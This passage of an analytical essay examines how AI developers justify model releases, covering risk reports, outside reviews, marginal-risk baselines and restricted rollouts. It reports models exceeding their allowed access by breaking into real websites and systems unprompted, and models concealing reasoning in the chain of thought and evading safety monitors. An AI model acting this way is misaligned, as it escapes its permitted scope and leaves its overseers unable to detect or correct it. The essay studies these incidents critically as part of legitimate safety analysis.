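Here *p* is the chance that the flaw exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition and does not help anyone measure *p*, *h*, or *u*.

Anthropic then argues that known flaws cause little expected harm, that severe pervasive flaws are very unlikely to exist, and that unknown context-dependent flaws also cause little expected harm. It adds that its safeguards would probably catch a catastrophe caused by a known or context-dependent flaw, and would be "somewhat likely" to catch one caused by a pervasive flaw. Mowshowitz rejects the last claim, because a pervasive flaw that is still unknown has by definition already escaped notice.

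Anthropic concedes that many of these claims fail if it is wrong about another one, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". A model has such capabilities if it can plan and carry out something harmful without leaving signs that people would notice, for instance in its written reasoning.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a pervasive flaw, and that safeguards would miss half of the resulting harm. She multiplies the two and gets 0.5%. But if the model can act covertly, it can deceive both the tests and the monitoring, so she would raise the two figures to 20% and 95%, which gives 19%. If she is 90% confident that the model cannot act covertly, her overall figure is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 19%, or about 2.4%. This is nearly five times her first answer, and about four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong about covert abilities.

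The August report itself contains evidence against being very confident. Developers can look for hidden plans by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is less reliable if training has rewarded the model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to leave out anything a grader would dislike. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accidentally rewarded the chain of thought in several models, including in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. It had previously thought it had fixed almost all such errors, but then found more.

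Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz disagrees that the arguments support "very low", partly because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the whole risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the risk "medium", though he still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. He had expected Anthropic's arguments to be stronger, and reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

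Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the same argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

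METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion for a reason that will no longer hold when the models become more capable. This effectively puts a time limit on METR's agreement, though Anthropic's formula contains none. If a model released next year can act covertly, Anthropic will have to rely on the safeguards and training that METR found unconvincing, and it cannot cite this review to support them.

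### What outside reviewers could publish

METR's reviews are the best outside evidence about these decisions to accept risk, but Anthropic set the terms of the reviews. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

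In November, METR had much better access, including extensive data that Anthropic has not made public, but Anthropic also removed more. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

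Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would help competitors do the same, and Anthropic considers faster AI progress a danger in itself. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion. METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are, as most system cards do not.

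Anthropic's policy sets reasonable conditions for choosing reviewers. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on continuing to work with companies like Anthropic. Reviewers must also assess whether the redactions are justified. But the policy asks them to comment within 30 days, and the chief executive can approve a release without their agreement. A critical review may still embarrass Anthropic into changing its mind.

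The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A misaligned model would have good reason to approve the assessment, but its criticisms can still be useful because readers can check them. Mowshowitz says he shares one of them, the worry that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may improve its scores more than the alignment itself.

### Two sentences on benefits

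Anthropic's policy requires it to explain why the benefits justify the risks. The executive summary of the February report does so in two sentences. Anthropic writes that the risks are low for each of the main threats, and that its work therefore passes the cost-benefit test, because it lets the company do various things that may benefit society. The formal determination starts on page 91, which has three other headings. The analysis of sabotage by AI models takes up 45 pages.

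The February argument justifies the company's existence more than it justifies any particular release. It gives no reason to release a model if Anthropic could have done the same work without releasing it. Anthropic might reply that its Risk Reports assess all of its work together, and that it could not afford to do the work without selling models. That may well be true, but the same reasoning would justify almost any profitable, low-risk release.

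Mowshowitz reports that the August edition reached the same conclusion as February's, although three of the four risk ratings had gone up. Perhaps the benefits were so much greater than the risks in February that a modest increase made no difference, or perhaps the ratings have little effect on the conclusion. Readers cannot tell which, because the ratings are given in words and the size of the benefits is not stated. Mowshowitz sees both sides of the argument, but he points out that Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about whether it should exist.

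OpenAI made a more specific case for GPT-5.6, even though its framework's release rule did not require one. Its tests suggested that the models were better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI argued that releasing the models widely would therefore give defenders a chance to repair their systems first, and warned that this chance might shrink as models got better at attacking. This benefit comes from the release itself and goes partly to the people the release endangers. The argument would be even stronger if OpenAI had estimated how many defenders would make the repairs in time.

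Anthropic's policy also allows it to argue that other developers' models pose much the same risk anyway, but it needs extra approval if it relies heavily on this argument. Anthropic has little need for the argument when it rates every risk as low.

### Harms outside the frameworks

A developer can follow its framework and still say nothing about a harm it foresees if the framework does not cover that harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The four threats in Anthropic's Risk Reports do not include cyberattacks, which OpenAI treats as one of its main categories. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack is unlikely to be catastrophic by itself, but he finds the omission odd. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report,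 also notes that the report's list of threats is not exhaustive.

Anthropic says its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects. This focus is defensible, because a framework that covered everything would probably get less attention from the people who apply it. But most harms that developers can forecast with any precision are not catastrophic. The hypothetical company that expected its voice-copying model to cause 500 frauds could adopt either framework word for word without having to mention fraud.

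Developers do report some of these ordinary harms in system cards, where they tend to accept them by comparing the new model with the last one. OpenAI accepted the forecast rise in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 because the rise "does not materially change the model's overall risk profile". On a test of how well models avoid overwriting a user's work while editing files, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, which OpenAI described as slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Failures rose from 12% to 17% of cases, an increase of about two-fifths. The test is deliberately difficult, so people will lose their work much less often in practice.

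Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a slow decline. On OpenAI's test of graphic violence, which also used difficult cases, GPT-5.2 avoided a forbidden response 87.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 83.1%, GPT-5.5 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.8%. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 had done worse than earlier models in this category, and it gives extra protection to users it believes are under 18. Two of the three declines were small enough to pass as ordinary variation, but the total drop was almost 17 percentage points. A minimum score set before testing would catch even a gradual decline.

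## Is it a justification that others will release similar models anyway?

Developers often defend a release by pointing out that people can already get similar help elsewhere. They argue that if a fraudster could get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding theirs would protect nobody and would deprive honest customers of it. This argument is about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Absolute risk is the model's total risk, regardless of what other developers do.

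The argument is sometimes clearly right, as when a chatbot only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, developers usually measure marginal risk, meaning the risk the AI adds to what already exists.

But "somebody else would have done it" is also an old excuse. The servant who helped his master through the window could have said that another servant would have held the ladder. He might have been right, but few people would think that was enough to excuse him.

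### Three baselines

A claim about marginal risk means little until we know what the developer is comparing its model with. Suppose a novice who wants to make a toxin has a 1% chance of succeeding with books and a search engine, a 4% chance with the best model now available, and a 5% chance with a new model. A rival will release an equally capable model in three months. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the baseline:

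| Baseline | Novice's chance without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 1% | 4 points |
| Models available today | 4% | 1 point |
| Models that rivals will soon release | 5% after three months | 1 point for three months, then nothing |

All three answers are correct, so a developer can pick the one that suits it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines, and some compare their models with human performance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that most safety frameworks test whether a model "uniquely" enables a harm, usually in comparison with other AI models. Taken literally, such a test can flag only the first model that enables a harm, because no later model does so uniquely.

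A developer also should not be able to justify a release by pointing to a danger that it helped make normal. If a company may count its own models in the comparison, it can release the 4% model this year and use it to excuse the 5% model next year.

A developer that measures its added risk against rivals' future models has to forecast when those models will be released. Suppose the first model of its kind creates a 1.2% yearly chance of a disaster, and a second one would add nothing. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent in three months, the first company adds only a quarter of a year's risk, or 0.3 percentage points. But if there is only an even chance that the rival will release by then, and otherwise it will release nothing that year, the expected addition is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.75 points, two and a half times as much. Companies routinely launch products late, so a developer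 that treats a rival's plans as certain is probably understating its own contribution.

### What the companies' policies allow

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise about absolute risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

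Many people missed the exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, concedes that people could easily think the company was binding itself "to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but now promises more modest ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For instance, protecting its models from theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

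Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets conditions for using the marginal argument. They apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe any benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report.

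These are sensible conditions for an argument that will always tempt a company under pressure. But they leave a gap because they apply only once Anthropic itself has judged the industry's risk to be high. Its definition of the argument also refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent those risks, but its rivals could, and a government could make them do so.

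The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic reserves the first two for "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | At least match their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
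| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that the list omits the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong rival has weaker safety measures. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the list does not cover. This is better than not addressing those cases, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

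OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar clause. If another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

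Public acknowledgement is the most valuable of these conditions because it gives outsiders a chance to object. The other conditions are easier to meet than they look, because once one dangerous model is available without safeguards, almost any further release adds little to the overall risk, and it is not hard for a developer to be more protective than a company with no safeguards.

### Testing an open model at its worst

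The choice of baseline matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer that chooses the wrong one cannot recall the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Because users could train away the models' refusals, testing them as released would have revealed little about what an attacker could do.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss further training to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the resulting models with closed models and other open ones.

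Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model nearly matched it without malicious training. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

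The study supports two arguments. The comparison with o3 concerns absolute risk and suggests that gpt-oss would stay below OpenAI's danger threshold even if an attacker retrained it. This comparison could not show that the marginal risk was low, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's servers, with its safeguards in place. The comparison with open models concerns marginal risk, and if anything it overstated the risk from gpt-oss, because an attacker could retrain the other models too.

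The finding about absolute risk is the more reassuring one, because if gpt-oss had been dangerous, the existence of an equally dangerous open model would have been little comfort. But the study could measure only what OpenAI's researchers were able to get out of the model in 2025, and somebody may find a better way to retrain it. However, a model's marginal risk usually falls as stronger open models appear, so an attacker who waits for a better method may have no reason to use gpt-oss.

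### Five companies and a 2% risk

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that together create a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. An attacker who can't use one model will try another, so removing any one model would lower the chance only to 1.9%. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds just 0.1 percentage points to that chance.

The five claims add up to 0.5 points. The other 1.5 points, three-quarters of the risk, do not appear in anybody's account, although they would disappear if all five companies withdrew. To see where they went, suppose that the risk grew like this as the companies released their models one after another:

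| Models available | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.1 points |

The first company added 1.2 points when it released its model. Now that four others have released similar models, it can say that it adds 0.1, although its model has not changed and the world has become more dangerous.

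The right number depends on who is using it and for what. A company that cannot influence the other four should use 0.1 points when estimating the effect of its own withdrawal. A government considering a rule for all five should use the full 2 points. If the companies had to pay into a compensation fund, 0.4 points each would be fairer. This is also each company's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the five could have released their models.

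Even 0.1 points amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, though a company could describe it as "only 5% of the total". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against judging increases in relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A company that discounts the harm from its model because others will release similar ones anyway also has to discount the benefit, since a student or a cancer researcher can switch to a rival's model as easily as an attacker can. Anthropic accepted this in its February Risk Report, where it said it would focus on benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole.

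In the same report, Anthropic considered its own marginal risk and also asked how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The second question is a useful check on the marginal argument. In the example the answer is 2%, and none of the five companies could reduce it by pointing at the others. The check works less well when companies differ. A careful company surrounded by careless ones will get a low figure because it assumes the others are as careful as it is, and the actual danger may be much higher.

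### A baseline that keeps rising

Each new model becomes part of the baseline against which later models are judged. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the result as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk grows across the industry without anyone detecting it. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the last one, every developer can call its own increase modest. But after ten releases, which would take less than two years at one every two months, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1^10).

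Comparing each model only with earlier ones can hide the trend, as with OpenAI's scores on graphic violence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points to an alternative: comparing each model with what people could do without AI, which would show the total change.

Another remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need to recruit, where "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model released in 2027 would therefore face the same test as one released in 2026, however many dangerous models had appeared in between. But a fixed baseline eventually stops describing the choice a developer faces. If ten other models already help people make a weapon, withholding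 the eleventh may achieve little, and a developer should be able to say so as long as it also reports the total.

Predictions that others will release similar models can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend three more months on safeguards. Each predicts that the other will launch in March, decides that its own launch will therefore make little difference, and launches in March. Both predictions come true only because both companies acted on them, but their accuracy makes the reasoning seem better than it was. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

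### When a release speeds up rivals

A developer's release can also lead competitors to release similar models sooner. If a competitor launches in September instead of December because of it, the release is partly the cause of three extra months of risk from the competitor's model. The developer can't then justify the release by saying that this risk would have existed anyway.

In February, Anthropic listed ways in which it may help other developers catch up. They can distil its models by training their own on Claude's answers, learn from leaks, or study how its products behave. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. The company called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that its risks were low, because the rivals it helps may not have comparable safeguards.

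Mowshowitz, writing about the August edition, adds that companies try harder when they are behind. He thinks Anthropic's success has made OpenAI try much harder.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence of distillation. It covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, and that case was an illicit distillation attempt. We cannot infer from a selection of notable cases how common distillation is or how much goes undetected, but this one shows that somebody thought the strongest models were worth copying. A copy might have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

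Anthropic was undecided about whether speeding up AI development is bad overall, but it thought acceleration could increase the risk in three ways. Researchers would have less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. Developers would have less time to improve their safeguards, and the rest of the world would have less time to adapt and regulate.

It also gave three ways acceleration could reduce the risk. Democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian states. Highly advanced AI might arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It might also arrive before computer hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could suddenly speed up even more.

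Mowshowitz finds the second list entirely unconvincing. He accepts that acceleration might be good overall because it brings the benefits of AI sooner, but he thinks we should strongly presume that it makes the risks worse. The point about democracies is particularly hard to reconcile with the rest of the passage, because it supports acceleration only if democracies speed up more than their rivals, and distillation and leaks help whoever is behind, in any country. The point about hardware is better, because slower progress now could in principle lead to more abrupt progress later, though nobody seems to know how large that effect would be.

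### Would it help if one company stopped?

The best reply to these objections is that a careful company may make things worse by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused to build safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and, Anthropic says, to "advance the public benefit".

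This is a serious argument. In the five-company example, one company's withdrawal leaves 95% of the risk in place. If that company had been discovering better safeguards and sharing them with the rest, the risk might even rise. Anthropic's February report offers some support. It lists methods Anthropic developed and published for testing models and making safeguards harder to bypass, and argues that other companies are more likely to copy a safeguard once a competitive company has shown that it is affordable.

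Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The argument is therefore a prediction. It assumes that a pause would last long enough for the company to lose its position, that its rivals are less careful, and that they would keep going. A company should check these assumptions each time it makes the argument. None of them is obvious for a delay of a month, and every company may believe it is the most careful when at most one can be.

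Williams and Freund thought that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments and competitors to act. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable while justifying a release would not have the same effect. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they ended up preferring the new policy. A company that kept the old promise but used the exception would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks.

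They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. If several of them now decide that they can't act alone either, Anthropic will have helped make its prediction about its competitors look more accurate.

A developer also has many options between full speed and a complete stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes pacing across the industry from pacing within one company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. A developer that cannot slow the industry can still delay its own release by two weeks to fix a filter, and the argument about a lone pause does not apply to a delay that short.

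### Is release the lesser evil?

One of de Zwart's reasons for permitting a foreseen harm was the belief that not acting would be worse. The claim that others will release similar models anyway does not support that belief by itself. If the claim is true, the harm will be about the same whether or not the company releases its model, so the release is neither the lesser evil nor the greater one. The company still needs a reason to take part, just as the servant would have needed a reason to hold the ladder himself.

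A company that justifies a release by arguing that delay would leave careless rivals in front is claiming that release is the lesser evil, so it needs to compare the alternatives before it decides. It should be able to name the rivals it expects to benefit from a delay and say how their safeguards are worse. It should also estimate how far it would fall behind and what safety work it would have to abandon.

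A developer should also distinguish a worse result for the world from a worse result for itself, which Ellsberg's presidents failed to do. Anthropic rightly says it does not regard its position as something to preserve "at all costs", but it does not say what would make it give that position up. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, accepts that there is a case for a responsible company to move faster than its competitors, but points out that this does not justify everyone moving fast.

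One test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would also bind its competitors. If it would prefer to slow down and continues only because the others will not, a rule for everyone gives it what it wants. In March 2026, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic was doing less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for, though they acknowledged that the political environment was difficult. Anthropic has backed some safety laws, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it has urged its rivals to help build an international system of AI arms control. It also said that slowing the technology down, if that could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". A company that believes this has a reason to keep pressing for such rules even if it would lose customers as a result.

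## When do developers hold a model back or limit who can use it?

A developer with good reasons to release a model still has to decide how widely to release it. If a narrower release would do nearly as much good with much less harm, those reasons do not justify the wider one. Suppose a model is good at finding security flaws, and its developer makes these (invented) forecasts for the first year:

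| Who can use it | Flaws fixed | Attacks it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 200 vetted organisations | 8,000 | 2 |
| Everyone, with filters | 9,000 | 40 |
| Everyone, as open weights | 9,500 | 400 |

General access would lead to 9,000 fixes and 40 attacks, while limited access would lead to 8,000 of those fixes and only 2 attacks. To justify general access, the developer therefore has to show that the 1,000 extra fixes, plus whatever good the model does outside security, outweigh the 38 extra attacks. For open weights, another 500 fixes would have to outweigh another 360 attacks.

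### From no release to open weights

Developers have roughly five options:

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release or use | Nobody | Change its mind | A model OpenAI deactivated |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Monitor all use and stop it | Anthropic's Model 2 |
| Vetted users | Selected organisations | Check who they are and cut them off | Claude Mythos Preview |
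| General access with filters | Any customer | Tighten the filters or withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing about copies already downloaded | gpt-oss |

The options run from the most restrictive to the least, but a more restrictive option is not always safer. Fortune (2026) reports that the deactivated OpenAI model, which nobody outside OpenAI could use, had played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face.

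### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic foresaw that criminals and hostile states would use a model like this to attack hospitals, banks and power grids.

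Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could use it only for defence, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. The idea was that defenders who find a flaw first can fix it for everybody. Such a head start probably helps more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can often release a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer.

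Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its decision to limit access to the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's four threats do not include cyberattacks, and the company judged that all four risks remained low. It could therefore have sold the model to everyone without breaking its own rules. Anthropic did not say who made the decision.

The nearest precedent was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it was unsure how people would use a model that wrote fluent text. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

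### Was the danger real?

A company can get a lot of publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, so outside checks are valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

The research organisation Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an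 early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, free software that people had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

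On balance, this evidence supports Anthropic's decision. An attacker needs a working exploit, and Epoch AI thought that if everyone had a model like this, software companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. But the evidence also suggests that defenders could have done some of Glasswing's work earlier, with models already on sale.

### Claude Fable 5

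On June 2 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the one in Glasswing, to everyone.

Anthropic probably did not invent the missing safeguards in a week. Under the safeguards described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when a customer asks Fable 5 a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. On June 2 Anthropic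 had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It seems to have given up some precision for strength, though it may also have applied a lower standard than the one it had described a week earlier.

If the filters work, this is a good way to keep most of the benefit while avoiding much of the harm. An accountant gets nearly the full value of the stronger model, while a hacker gets only the weaker one. Security researchers bear most of the burden. Penn could not say when more of them could apply for the version with fewer filters. Anthropic opened an expanded scheme for them in October.

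Before launch, Anthropic ran its own tests on the model and had outsiders attack it. Epoch AI published its review two days after the release, so the review could not have influenced the decision.

Within days, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer. MeriTalk reports that the department lifted its restrictions after Anthropic added further safeguards against cyber misuse, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

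The order does not prove the June safeguards were inadequate, because governments make mistakes and have motives of their own. Still, Anthropic evidently could have launched with stronger protections if it had waited three more weeks. The shutdown also showed an advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in days, which would have been impossible if it had released the weights.

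### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because its own framework required it to do so until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

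OpenAI foresaw two ways that Astra could cause severe harm. Attackers might use it to break into well-protected systems, or it might break into them without being asked. The Hugging Face incident had already shown that OpenAI's models could break into systems unasked. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28.

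By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and it planned to add more defenders later.

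OpenAI announced on September 1 that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, although it was still testing them with a new round of attacks. It released Astra two days later.

On launch day, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there (*Safety overview*, 2026). When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. One of OpenAI's safeguards had therefore become less reliable just as the model became more dangerous. OpenAI pointed out that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests, but this is reassuring only if the tests would catch a model that was hiding its misbehaviour.

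OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the August announcement. It says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and a postponed launch is the kind of sacrifice that Walzer's standard requires. But OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those four weeks it would have needed anyway. It also did not name the people who approved the release, although its framework gives that decision to the company's leadership. It promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

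### Model 2

Nobody outside Anthropic can use its Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release and that Model 2 is one of them, so its stated reason for holding the model back was not caution.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use the unreleased model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic calls it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many of these tasks.

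The worry is that such a model might sabotage the company's work or speed up AI research dangerously. Anthropic rated both risks low in August, and METR later agreed with the ratings but doubted some of the reasons for them. Anthropic did not say who chose to keep the model internal. Perhaps nobody had to make a difficult decision, since an experimental model may not be worth turning into a product.

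Keeping a model internal should not count as a sacrifice when the developer still gets what it wants from the model. A company that uses Model 2 to build its next product gets most of the benefit, while outsiders still bear some of the risk. SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased Anthropic model was responsible for one of the three break-ins during the company's tests.

### Learning from gradual release

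OpenAI has argued for years that holding models back can itself be dangerous. It prefers "iterative deployment", releasing a series of gradually more capable models. No company can predict everything that millions of people will do with a model, so developers need to learn from real use. Society also needs time to adapt, and people can adjust to several small changes more easily than to one large one. A developer that worked in secret for five years might release a model with flaws it had not foreseen, to a public with no laws or habits for dealing with it.

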